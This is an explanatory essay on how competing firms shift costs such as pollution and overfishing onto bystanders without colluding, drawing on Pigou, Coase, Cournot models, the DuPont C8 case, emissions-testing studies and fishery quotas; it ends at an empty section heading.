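# How competing firms shift costs onto third parties without collusion, and what it suggests about AI agents

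## Costs that fall on bystanders, and why no agreement between firms is needed

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on someone who did not agree to it and is not paid for the cost or charged for the benefit. Pollution is the textbook case. Smoke from a factory dirties the laundry and damages the lungs of people who neither own the factory nor buy its goods, and the price of the goods does not cover the damage. Economists have studied externalities since the early twentieth century, mainly to work out when and how governments should intervene. When many rival firms cause the same kind of harm, the total can grow large without any firm intending it or any firms agreeing to it.

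Suppose ten mills share a river. Each produces one batch of dirty water a year, which its owner can treat at a cost of 10 or dump for nothing. Economists call the treatment abatement, meaning spending or effort that reduces the harm from a given output. Each untreated batch does harm worth 3 to each of ten households downstream, so a mill that dumps saves 10 and costs the households 30 in total. That 30 is the marginal external cost of dumping, meaning the harm to others from one more unit of the activity.

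Each owner saves 10 by dumping her waste instead of treating it, whether the other nine mills treat theirs or dump it. Dumping is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. Every mill has the same dominant strategy, so all ten dump, and together they save 100. Each household suffers 3 from each of the ten mills, which makes 30 per household and 300 in all.

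The result is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium in a country where everyone does it, but it is not a dominant strategy, because a driver would want to switch in a country where everyone else drives on the left. Dumping is a dominant strategy for the mills, because no change in the others' behaviour would give an owner a reason to stop. An owner with a conscience could treat her waste anyway. She would pay 10 and the harm would fall from 300 to 270, but if competition had already pushed the price of cloth down to the costs of a mill that dumps, she would run at a loss.

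The households downstream are bystanders, or third parties, meaning people harmed by an activity who are neither its producers nor its customers. They can't put pressure on the firms by shopping elsewhere, as an unhappy customer could, because they don't buy the cloth. The people who do buy it have no complaint and may even get it cheaper.

None of this requires collusion, which is an open or tacit agreement among rivals to act together. An agreement wouldn't change the outcome either. If the ten owners met to choose the most profitable policy for the group, they would choose to dump, since dumping earns them 100 in total and treatment earns them nothing. The 10 that each mill earns by dumping is enough to explain why all ten would begin in the same year, though it may look like a conspiracy. A law against conspiracy would not apply, because the owners made no agreement.

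### When rivals harm one another

In this version of the example, the mills are on the shore of a lake and draw their working water from it. There are no households, but each mill's waste does 3 of harm to each of the other nine mills. The table shows one mill's yearly result compared with its result on an unpolluted lake.

| Rivals that dump | River mill, treats | River mill, dumps | Lake mill, treats | Lake mill, dumps |
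|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 4 | 0 | +10 | −12 | −2 |
| 9 | 0 | +10 | −27 | −17 |

In every row, on both the river and the lake, a mill does 10 better by dumping, so dumping is a dominant strategy in both places. When all ten mills dump, each river mill ends up 10 better off than if none did, but each lake mill ends up 17 worse off and would sign a binding agreement to stop.

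The lake is an example of a reciprocal externality, a harm that rivals do to one another, so all of them would gain from joint restraint. The river is an example of a unidirectional externality, in which the harm falls only on outsiders and those who cause it gain nothing from restraint, even joint restraint. *The Environment as a Commodity*, by the economist Partha Dasgupta (1989), explains the reciprocal kind with cattle on a common pasture. Each extra cow leaves less grass for everyone else's cattle, and a joint limit benefits all the users about equally if they are in similar positions.

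The lake mills share an interest in stopping, but each still gains 10 by cheating on a deal to stop. The shared interest does let them enforce a deal themselves. Suppose the owners agree to treat their waste and announce that if anyone dumps, all will dump from then on. A mill that cheats gains 10 this year and loses 17 in every later year, so keeping the deal is more profitable for any owner who values next year's money at more than about 37 percent of this year's. Dasgupta described social norms in the same way, as unwritten contracts that hold because people stop co-operating with anyone who breaks them. He added that the parties must be able to see what the others do and must care enough about the future. The river mills cannot enforce a deal this way, because a mill there loses nothing when its rivals dump. The households do lose, but they have nothing to withhold from the mills.

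Many real cases lie between the river and the lake. Carbon dioxide harms the countries that emit it along with everyone else, but not in proportion to their emissions. In 1989 Dasgupta gave the example of Brazil, which bore only a small part of the worldwide cost of clearing its own forest. He thought mutual cuts were a plausible bargain where the parties damage each other about equally, but much less plausible where the damage runs mostly one way. In one-way cases, he expected that outsiders would have to pay the country doing the damage, perhaps by forgiving some of its debt. Harm to people not yet born is the extreme case, because they can neither retaliate nor make an offer. Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Institutions and Ecological Systems, 1*, counts them among those on whom externalities fall.

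### Harm that reaches people through prices

The waste in the river is a technological externality, meaning that it affects others directly. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices, such as a higher rent or a lower wage. Suppose an old mill sells 100 bolts of cloth a year at 5 each, and a newcomer with better looms brings the price down to 4. If the old mill still sells 100 bolts, its owner loses 100 a year, but the buyers of those bolts save 100, so the two sums cancel. When waste fouls the households' water, no one has a gain that matches their loss.

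The British economist Arthur Pigou worked this out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for the harder case in which the old machines fall idle. New machinery takes over a unit of output only when it can make that unit for less than the old machinery's running cost. The price then drops by at least as much as the old owner earned on that unit above running cost, so the buyer's gain still covers the owner's loss. Pigou was answering people who wanted railways to compensate canal companies, and town councils that kept out electric light to protect their own gasworks. He called their reasoning a fallacy. If governments had accepted it, almost anyone whose improvement undercut an established business would have owed that business damages.

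Pecuniary gains and losses cancel only in total, and only if prices are competitive. The old mill's owner still loses money, and so does a weaver whose wage falls. Economists who set pecuniary harms aside mean that these harms do not make the economy as a whole produce less than it could. Whether the losers deserve help is a separate question. Technological harms do reduce the total, as when the ten river mills destroy 300 to save 100.

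### Pigou and Coase

Pigou's book gave the subject its standard form, though much of the analysis had already appeared in his *Wealth and Welfare* of 1912. He distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets from it, from its social net product, which is what everyone gets from it, losses included. For a mill that dumps, the private net product of dumping is 10 and the social net product is minus 20. Owners follow the private figure, so self-interest puts resources where they do the most good only when the two figures agree. Pigou's examples of the gap included a factory built in a residential area, cars that wear out the roads, and the sale of alcohol, against which he wanted to count the cost of the police and prisons it made necessary. He argued that a better contract between buyer and seller cannot close the gap, because the injured person is not a party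 to it. The state can, through "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints", most obviously bounties and taxes. He cited the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol and the British petrol duty that paid for roads. For the layout of towns, he thought that money incentives might not be enough and that a public authority had to control building directly.

Today, a Pigouvian tax means a charge per unit of a harmful activity, set equal to the harm that unit does to others. In the river example, the tax would be 30 per batch, so every mill would rather spend 10 on treatment. Pigou's successors supplied most of this precision. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) found that Pigou gave little detail about taxes and supported them only with qualifications. Coase also repeated Francesco Forte's observation that Pigou classed smoke prevention as an unpaid service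 to the town, although his followers remembered him classing smoke as an uncompensated harm. Pigou's classification suggests paying factory owners to prevent smoke, whereas his followers would have taxed those who didn't.

Until then, economists of nearly every political leaning had accepted Pigou's view, according to Econlib's short biography *Ronald H. Coase*. Ronald Coase, a British economist then at the University of Virginia, objected to how they framed the question. They saw A harming B and asked how to restrain A. But restraining A harms A, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. One of his cases was an English lawsuit of 1879. A London confectioner had run noisy machinery for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against his kitchen wall and could not hear his patients' chests over the noise. The court stopped the machinery. Coase argued that the dispute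 arose from both the machine and the consulting room, and that the economic choice was between more doctoring and more confectionery.

Coase called this the "reciprocal nature" of harm, a phrase easily confused with a reciprocal externality, in which rivals damage each other. The river mills do not damage each other, but their harm is still reciprocal in Coase's sense because cleaning the river costs each of them 10.

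He went on to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the same use of resources whichever of them held the legal right. If the households have a right to clean water, a mill would have to offer them 30 for a permission worth 10 to it, so it treats its waste. If the mills have a right to dump, the households can offer each mill between 10 and 30 to stop, which leaves both sides better off. The river ends up clean under either rule. If dumping saved each mill 40, the mills would dump under either rule, and they should by Coase's standard, which is the total value of production. The rule still affects who pays. The households pay nothing if they hold the right and at least 100 if the mills do, and Coase's analysis set aside whether that is fair.

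Coase pressed his disagreement with Pigou furthest over the sparks from railway engines, which set fire to woods along the line. Pigou had cited the uncompensated damage as a cost that private business imposes on others. Coase found that a railway running steam engines without authority from Parliament was liable for every fire, and that Parliament's authority removed this liability unless the railway had been careless. He then made up figures to show that making railways pay might not be an improvement. Two trains a day provide services worth 250 a year, cost 100 to run and burn 120 of crops. Taken alone, the second train is a waste, because it adds 100 in services against 50 in running costs and 60 in burnt crops. But if the railway must pay for fires, farmers beside the line no longer mind whether their crops burn, so they plant more there, and Coase supposed that the losses double. Even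 a single train then earns 150 and costs 170, including compensation, and the line closes. Without liability, farmers abandon the riskiest land. That gives up crops worth 160 but frees labour and materials to produce 150 elsewhere, and the railway adds 20 to total output (250 − 100 − 120 − 160 + 150). Coase acknowledged that liability comes out ahead with other figures. The example works because the people harmed can also change what they do, which a rule aimed only at the railway doesn't account for.

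Much of Coase's article is about what happens when bargaining is costly. Someone has to find the people to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, the deal does not happen, and the outcome depends on who held the legal right to begin with. On the river, stopping one mill is worth 3 to each household, but the households would have to pay the mill more than 10. At least four must therefore contribute, while the other six get cleaner water for nothing, and each household would prefer to be one of the six. Coase believed that economists tended to overrate government regulation, but he also wrote that it was particularly likely to improve matters where the harm affects many people, as smoke does.

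## Pollution by rival firms, and how it changes with their number

Each of the ten river mills made one batch of dirty water a year, so ten mills did ten times the harm of one. Real firms also choose how much to produce, and rivals affect that choice. A single seller holds back output to keep its price up. Several sellers hold back less, so together they sell and pollute more, even if they all use the same process as the single seller.

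### Output and harm in a Cournot market

Economists usually model this with Cournot competition, in which a fixed number of firms each choose how much to produce, and total output sets the price. The price is a − Q, where Q is total output, so each extra unit lowers the price of every unit by 1. Each unit costs c to make and does harm e to bystanders. There are N identical firms, and for now none of them can clean up its pollution.

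A firm that produces q earns a − Q − c on each unit. Making one more unit earns it that margin but lowers the price by 1, so it loses q in total on the units it was already selling. It therefore expands until the margin has fallen to q, which gives q = a − c − Q. Every firm is in the same position, so all produce the same amount and Q = Nq. Solving gives q = (a − c)/(N + 1) and total output Q = N(a − c)/(N + 1). The harm e does not enter the calculation because no firm pays for it.

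Total output rises with the number of firms, N, because a firm that expands lowers the price for every seller but ignores the other sellers' losses. A monopolist bears the whole loss from the lower price, while one of ten equal firms bears a tenth of it. This harm between rivals is pecuniary, so buyers gain what the sellers lose.

The best output maximizes the combined gains of buyers and firms, minus the harm to bystanders. One more unit is worth a − Q to its buyer, costs c to make and does e of harm, so it is worth making only while a − Q exceeds c + e. The best output is therefore a − c − e. The table uses a − c = 100 and e = 40. The buyers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

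| Sellers | Output | Price above unit cost | All firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Harm to bystanders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 | 2,667 | 1,778 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 | 3,472 | 3,333 | 1,528 |
| Perfect competition | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Best output | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

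Under perfect competition, where there are so many sellers that none can affect the price, harm is twice what it is under monopoly. Most of the increase comes from the first few entrants. The second firm adds 667 to the harm, the next three together add another 667, and all later entrants together add the last 667. Even counting the harm, a monopolist produces slightly too little, but two firms produce too much.

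This implies that a cartel would be good for bystanders. If the five firms agreed to act as one seller and shared an output of 50, harm to bystanders would fall by 1,333. The price would rise from 16.7 to 50 above cost, so buyers would lose 2,222 and the firms would gain 1,111. Society as a whole would gain 222.

That last figure depends on how harmful the product is. The cartel cuts output to raise its price, and it would cut by just as much if the product were harmless. In this example, a cartel of the five firms raises the net gain only if the harm per unit is above 33.3. If the harm per unit were 10, the cartel would reduce the harm to bystanders by 333 and earn the firms 1,111 more, but buyers would lose 2,222, leaving society 778 worse off.

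Firms with few rivals already hold back output, so the Pigouvian tax that corrects such a market is lower than the harm per unit. *Pollution, Pigouvian Taxes, and Asymmetric International Oligopoly* (Long and Soubeyran, 1998) traces this result to James Buchanan's 1969 work on monopoly. A government that taxes emissions can still break up cartels. In a model by Espinola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia (2025), in *Environmental Policy*, emission fees do not affect how easily firms sustain a cartel when no authority polices it. When an authority does, the fees make its audits, its leniency for firms that confess and its whistleblower rewards work better.

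### When firms can clean up

Now suppose that a firm can remove all the harm from its output for 15 a unit. This is worth doing because it spares bystanders 40, but no firm gains from it. In the Cournot model with abatement in Gautier's *Emissions taxes and product differentiation in the presence of foreign firms*, each firm cuts its emissions until the cost of cutting one more unit equals the emission tax. Without a tax, a firm has no reason to start cutting, however many rivals it has.

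The number of rivals does affect what cleaning up would cost a firm that did it anyway. A monopolist's profit would fall from 2,500 to 1,806, and bystanders would be spared the whole 2,000 in harm. The monopolist could afford this but has no financial reason to do it. With two firms, the one that cleans up alone sees its sales drop from 33.3 to 23.3 and its profit from 1,111 to 544. Its rival picks up some of those sales and does 200 more harm than before. With five firms, the clean one's sales drop from 16.7 to 4.2 and its profit from 278 to 17. With seven, it sells nothing, because its six rivals alone push the price down to 14.3 above the old unit cost, and cleaning up adds 15 to that cost.

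If a law made all five firms clean up, each would still earn 201. An owner might well accept a loss of 77 for the neighbours' sake but be unable to accept one of 260. The five would not adopt such a rule among themselves, though, unless each valued a clear conscience at 77 or more, because the rule would lower their profits and none of them suffers from the pollution.

### Whether owners can afford scruples

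The Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that owners of this kind value ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises. When rivals adopt a cheaper practice that an owner thinks is wrong, their costs fall, which lowers the market price and her income, so she gives up some of her ethical conduct. In the toughest markets, she must adopt the practice too or close.

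His examples were child labour, corruption, executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial ventures of universities, but not pollution. Corruption shows the mechanism best. An importer who bribes an official to waive a tariff has lower costs than an honest importer, who must then bribe too or lose the business. A bribe for a permit that the firm was entitled to anyway raises its costs, so competition doesn't spread it in the same way. Dumping waste is like the tariff bribe because it lowers a firm's costs.

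Shleifer concluded that campaigns work best against companies with rents, which are profits beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Protests can stop Nike from hiring children because Nike earns rents from its name. A subcontractor without rents can't survive by waiting for shoppers to care about child labor, since most of them want cheaper shoes and don't care who made them. Shleifer expected little from regulation where the state is weak. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as shoppers and through their governments. This was a general argument about growth, without data on any of the five practices.

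Many people who study business expect greener firms to recover the cost of being green, because such firms find it easier to attract staff, keep customers and raise money. If so, competition should help reduce pollution, because staff and customers who dislike what a firm does can go elsewhere. In the example with five firms, a firm that cleaned up alone would face no disadvantage if buyers knew which units were clean and would pay 15 more for each.

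Other economists have questioned whether competition weakens ethics. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, examined the excuse that if one supplier refuses, another will do it anyway. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by its results, but it may lower the standards of non-profits and of the most ethical suppliers, which is close to Shleifer's worry. Thanassoulis (2022) modelled markets with many small competing firms and found that such markets are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma stirs people's emotions, though a slow leak of an obscure chemical may stir very little emotion.

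### Car inspections and factory releases

Car inspections in New York State show how competition affects standards. Licensed private garages test exhaust emissions, and the state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, and all drivers want their cars to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say. A garage that fails a car also risks losing the owner's repair business. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the garage the next year, and servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee came to more than $2,200 a year.

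Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests by 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within a fifth of a mile and compared pass rates, controlling for the district and each car's make, model, age and mileage. An extra rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.1 of a percentage point. Since 7 percent of cars fail, this means that with each extra rival a station passes roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

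Bennett and colleagues checked whether stations with many neighbours passed more cars simply because they saw better-kept ones. They looked at 442 stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, and found that nearby stations did not raise their pass rates. They also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can help a car pass by wiping its fault memory shortly before the test, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so this works better on the older cars, and the effect of rivals showed up almost entirely in those. Stations in their first year of business responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones, and owners of luxury cars, who seldom shop around, got no extra leniency.

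No mechanic was observed cheating, but it is hard to explain all of this evidence any other way. It is less clear how widely the finding applies. The customers here wanted the rule broken, whereas people who buy a mill's cloth don't care either way, and garages might have had less need to cheat if they could have cut their prices. Unlike in the Cournot model, competition here made each test more harmful without increasing the number of tests.

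Studies of factories have instead found less pollution in more competitive industries. *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) used five years of data on thousands of plants in hundreds of industries. It measured concentration by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 100 percent for a monopoly and 20 percent for five equal firms. Plants released nearly 2 percent less toxic material for each percentage point by which the index was lower.

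The fall in each plant's releases doesn't by itself contradict the Cournot model. In the model, going from two equal sellers to five halves each seller's harm, from 1,333 to 667, even though the total rises. The same change lowers the concentration index from 50 to 20. A 2 percent fall in each plant's releases for each of those 30 points compounds to about 45 percent, close to the model's half. With two and a half times as many plants, total releases would then be more than a third higher. Simon and Prince looked for a rise in total pollution and found no evidence of one, and that finding counts against the model.

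Simon and Prince found signs that plants facing more competition both produced less and spent more on abatement. The model doesn't account for the extra spending on abatement, and its cause is still unclear. They found no evidence that it came from customers who dislike pollution, changes in regulation or newcomers' technology. Competition can't account for much of the long decline in toxic releases. According to Boston College's *Competition reduces toxic releases*, the median plant released 19,300 pounds a year in 1987 and less than 3,300 in 2007. If releases fall 2 percent for each point the index drops, the index would have had to drop by nearly 90 points out of 100 to explain that decline.

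*Competition, Chromium, and Contracts*, a study of firms that bid for contracts, found that competition alone had a negligible effect on the contractors' total chromium releases. How they used the metal mattered more, and those that built it into their products reported more waste. But after accounting for how firms used the metal, the study found that tougher bidding was associated with lower releases.

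### When buyers care

In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) model how competition could make firms cleaner. Two rivals sell cars, and one gets a chance to invent a car that pollutes γ times less. Buyers feel some guilt about their own emissions, and δ measures its strength. The inventor can charge γ^δ times the unit cost and take the whole market, because at that price the clean car is as good a deal as the rival's dirtier one sold at cost. If the new car pollutes half as much (γ = 2) and δ is 0.5, the price is 41 percent above cost and the profit is 29 percent of what buyers spend. If buyers feel no guilt, δ is zero and the inventor makes no profit.

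If the invention fails, the two firms sell identical cars. Under full competition they earn nothing, and if they collude perfectly each earns half of what the inventor would have earned. Success therefore adds twice as much to a firm's profit under competition as under collusion, so competing firms spend more on clean research. But competition also makes cars cheaper, so people buy more of them and emissions rise. When clean research is expensive, the effect of higher sales is larger and pollution rises with competition, as in the Cournot model. When research is cheap, pollution falls with competition. At intermediate research costs, pollution may rise at first and then fall as competition increases.

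Aghion and colleagues tested the model's predictions about research on 7,060 firms in the car industry across 25 countries, comparing 1998–2002 with 2008–2012. They measured how far each firm's patents had shifted from dirty to clean technology, and weighted public attitudes and competition in each country by how much that country mattered to the firm. Firms exposed to greener attitudes shifted further towards clean patents, and the shift was larger where competition was stronger. They estimate that realistic increases in both green attitudes and competition would boost clean innovation as much as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide. However, they measured patents and not pollution, and in the model both clean patents and pollution can increase at the same time.

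*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) adds evidence for the hopeful view. It found that firms that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Firms under competitive pressure also tended to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals, spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Lower injury rates mostly benefit workers, who can put pressure on a firm by taking a job elsewhere, which households downstream of a mill can't do.

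### DuPont and C8

DuPont, one of the largest and most admired American companies, was very unlike the struggling owner in Shleifer's argument. From 1951 to 2013 it used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon, mostly without telling outsiders what it was releasing. By 2003 its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had put more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company's managers knew and what the choice to pollute was worth to them.

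By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. In 1981 it monitored seven pregnant workers who had handled the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. It moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and it contained C8.

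The heads of the business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and pay for abatement, or keep using it without abatement. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared for a very profitable business. They chose to continue without abatement, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales asked whether this was a mistake from the shareholders' point of view. The company began to pay heavily only 33 years later, and in 2017 it settled the main group of lawsuits for $670.7 million. They calculated that $1 billion in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. The managers also had to consider the chance that nobody would ever make the company pay. Even if they had foreseen a billion-dollar penalty, skipping abatement was more profitable as long as they put the chance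 of paying it below 19 percent. At that probability, the expected loss was $19 million in 1984 dollars, about what abatement would have cost.

Nobody knows what odds the managers had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales thought the figure was unlikely to have been above 19 percent, because the truth came out through a string of unlikely events. First, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill sued without having heard of C8. A later settlement with the neighbours paid for an independent science panel, which in 2012 linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then, 3,500 of the 70,000 people who had drunk the water had one of the six.

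The usual checks on a company all failed in DuPont's case. Lawsuits came decades late. The American law on toxic chemicals exempted substances already in use when it took effect in 1976 and relied on companies to report bad news about their own products. DuPont also hired former regulators. Reputation did little to restrain the managers of the 1980s, because by the time the story broke they had died or retired, or the press never mentioned them. Customers did not know about the pollution, so they could not punish the company for it. Shapira and Zingales concluded that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when harm is delayed, spread out and probabilistic.

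They picked DuPont because theory made it an unlikely offender, and they did not claim to know how common such cases are. The documents also don't show that managers knowingly chose to hurt people. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out key findings. The case does show that a firm with comfortable profits and a good name will not necessarily clean up voluntarily. DuPont could afford to do so but, on the figures, had no financial reason to. In the early 2000s its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that it would stop making C8, and DuPont began making the chemical itself.

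## Overfishing by rival fleets, and the quotas meant to stop it

Fishing fleets have the same problem as the lake mills. Every boat leaves fewer fish for the others, but its owner counts only her own catch. The Canadian economist Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation came from the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of catching the fish. A good field earns rent because its owner can keep other farmers off it, but a good fishing ground under open access, where anyone may fish without limit or charge, attracts boats until the average boat only covers its costs. The fishermen in this account overfish without being careless, because a fish left in the water is worth nothing to someone who can't count on finding it there tomorrow.

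### What each extra fleet costs

In this model, a fish stock settles at size K if nobody fishes it. At size X it grows by rX(1 − X/K) a year, where r is its growth rate when fish are scarce, so it grows fastest at half of K. Each boat catches a fraction q of the stock a year, so E boats catch qEX. The stock settles where growth equals catch, at X = K(1 − qE/r). In the example below, q/r is 1/125, so each extra boat lowers the stock by 0.8 percent of K. A boat costs 1 a year to run and would catch fish worth 5 a year from an unfished stock. The price of fish is fixed.

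Each of E boats then earns a profit of 5(1 − E/125) − 1, which is (100 − E)/25. Open access leads to 100 boats, at which point the stock is down to 20 percent of K and no boat makes a profit. A single owner would run 50 boats. The stock would settle at 60 percent of K, each boat would earn 2, and total profit would be 100 a year, the maximum possible.

Fisheries with a fixed number of rival fleets fall between these extremes, and the Cournot reasoning applies to them. When a fleet of e boats adds another, it gains that boat's margin of (100 − E)/25 but loses 1/25 on each boat it already has, so it expands until e = 100 − E. With N equal fleets, E = Ne, which gives e = 100/(N + 1) and E = 100N/(N + 1). Total profit, E(100 − E)/25, is then 400N/(N + 1)², or a fraction 4N/(N + 1)² of the maximum profit of 100.

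| Fleets | Boats | Stock, % of unfished size | Value of catch | Profit, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 67 | 47 | 156 | 89 |
| 5 | 83 | 33 | 139 | 56 |
| 10 | 91 | 27 | 124 | 33 |
| 50 | 98 | 22 | 106 | 8 |
| Open access | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

Combined profits shrink in the same proportion as in the Cournot market, where five firms also earned 56 percent of what one would. Buyers in that market gained from lower prices, but the price of fish is fixed here, so nobody gains. Ten fleets use 91 boats to land less fish than 50 boats would, and the lost profit is spent on the extra boats and fuel.

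In this model, a fleet's best number of boats depends on how many the others send, so heavy fishing, unlike dumping in the river, is not a dominant strategy. Restraint by one fleet is nearly useless because the others respond by sending more boats. If one of ten fleets scraps half its boats, fishing improves for the other nine, and together they replace nine-tenths of the boats it scrapped.

The harm is still a reciprocal externality. If the ten fleets agreed on five boats each, every fleet would earn 10 a year instead of 3.3. But a fleet that broke the agreement and sent 27 boats would earn 30, and the other nine would earn 5.6 each.

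### Losers outside the fleets

Later fishers inherit whatever stock the present ones leave. The table makes the single owner look too good because it compares steady states and ignores impatience. Colin Clark (1973) showed in *The Economics of Overexploitation* that even a sole owner can profit from wiping out a slow-growing species such as a whale. If the stock grows by 3 percent a year and the bank pays 8 percent, the owner earns more by catching everything now and banking the money, as long as the last animals are cheap enough to catch.

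Overfishing also hurts shoppers, as the economist Parzival Copes explained in *The Backward-Bending Supply Curve of the Fishing Industry*. Suppose that rising demand doubles the price of fish in an open-access fishery. Boats can then break even when the stock is at 10 percent of its unfished size instead of 20 percent, so more boats join, and the catch the stock can sustain falls from 64 percent of its maximum to 36 percent.

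The people who gut, freeze and truck the fish have no say over how many boats go out. When Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, some 30,000 people lost their work, many of them onshore. Seabirds that eat the same fish and turtles that drown in the nets are even further removed from these decisions. The harm to these animals goes only one way, because a fleet that spares them gets nothing in return.

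### Hardin and Ostrom

Most people know the argument from the American biologist Garrett Hardin, whose essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) was mainly about population growth. He described a pasture open to all, much like Dasgupta's, and expected the herdsmen to keep adding animals until they had ruined it. Hardin proposed two remedies, private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) pointed out that he credited William Forster Lloyd's lectures of the 1830s but not Gordon, who had published the theory 14 years earlier. The economist Jonathan Karpoff (2021) judged the essay influential but conceptually flawed. Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity, whereas Gordon and the property-rights economists after him blamed the lack of property rights over the resource.

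The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged a different part of Hardin's argument, his assumption that the pasture is open to everyone. Many real commons belong to a village or a group of fishers who keep strangers out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected cases where such groups had looked after a shared resource for decades or centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fine.

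Elinor Ostrom described a fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, where about 100 fishers had fought over the best places to set their nets. From the 1970s, they listed the named fishing spots each September and assigned them by drawing lots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The rule was easy to police because a boat that overstayed would be in the way of the next fisher arriving to use that spot.

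Ostrom found common features in the cases that lasted. The users knew who had the right to fish or graze and could exclude others. They helped make the rules, watched one another, and punished a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily. Governments left them free to organise. These features describe in more detail the bargain that the lake mills could enforce. She also reported failures, including two on Turkey's west coast, around Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. Fishers with different boats and gear kept arriving there, no group could shut them out, and nobody agreed on rules.

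Ostrom and Hardin disagree less than they seem to. Both expected open access to ruin a resource, but Ostrom gave evidence that users often manage to restrict access themselves. Her cases were small, each involving 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. She studied only situations in which users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. This excluded one-way pollution, as on the river, and groups big enough to act as a cartel. Alanya's rota stopped the fights among fishers, but it would not protect turtles caught in their nets.

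World tuna fishing suggests the same limit on a larger scale. Nick Wyke (2026) reports in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* that just over 91 percent of assessed tuna stocks are at sustainable levels, after long efforts by the international bodies through which fishing nations manage them. According to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, more than half the stocks of highly migratory sharks are not at sustainable levels. Sharks breed slowly, so the same fishing hurts them more, which explains part of the gap. But the fishing nations also gave priority to the main commercial tunas, and Wyke reports that measures for sharks are only now being developed.

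### Halibut, and what a total limit leaves undone

Governments usually begin by limiting the total catch. If the limit is strict enough and they enforce it, the stock survives, but the fishery's rent is still lost because each fleet's share of the catch depends on how fast it fishes. Owners buy bigger and faster boats, the fleets reach the limit sooner, and the authorities shorten the season.

Pacific halibut is the standard example. Off British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990 (Grafton, Squires and Fox, *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, 2000). Off Alaska, the main grounds were open for only two or three days a year by the early 1990s. Crews went out on those days whatever the weather and worked around the clock. They cut loose gear they had no time to haul in, and the abandoned gear kept catching fish. Most of the year's halibut reached the docks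 at once, so processors froze it.

Canada then gave each licensed boat a fixed percentage of the total in 1991, and the United States did the same for Alaska in 1995. An owner with an individual quota could catch her fish in any month of the season and could no longer get more by catching them faster. In both places the season lengthened to about eight months. British Columbia's fishers sold 42 percent of their halibut fresh before the change and 94 percent after it, and fresh fish sold for a higher price. Owners could also sell or lease their quota, as firms can with tradable pollution permits, so the fish went to those who could catch them most cheaply. Alaska's halibut fleet fell from about 3,400 boats in 1994 to fewer than 2,000 within a few years.

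The quotas restored profits and probably saved some lives. A joint commission of the two countries had already managed the halibut under a total limit for decades, so the quotas weren't what rescued the fish.

### Do catch shares save fish?

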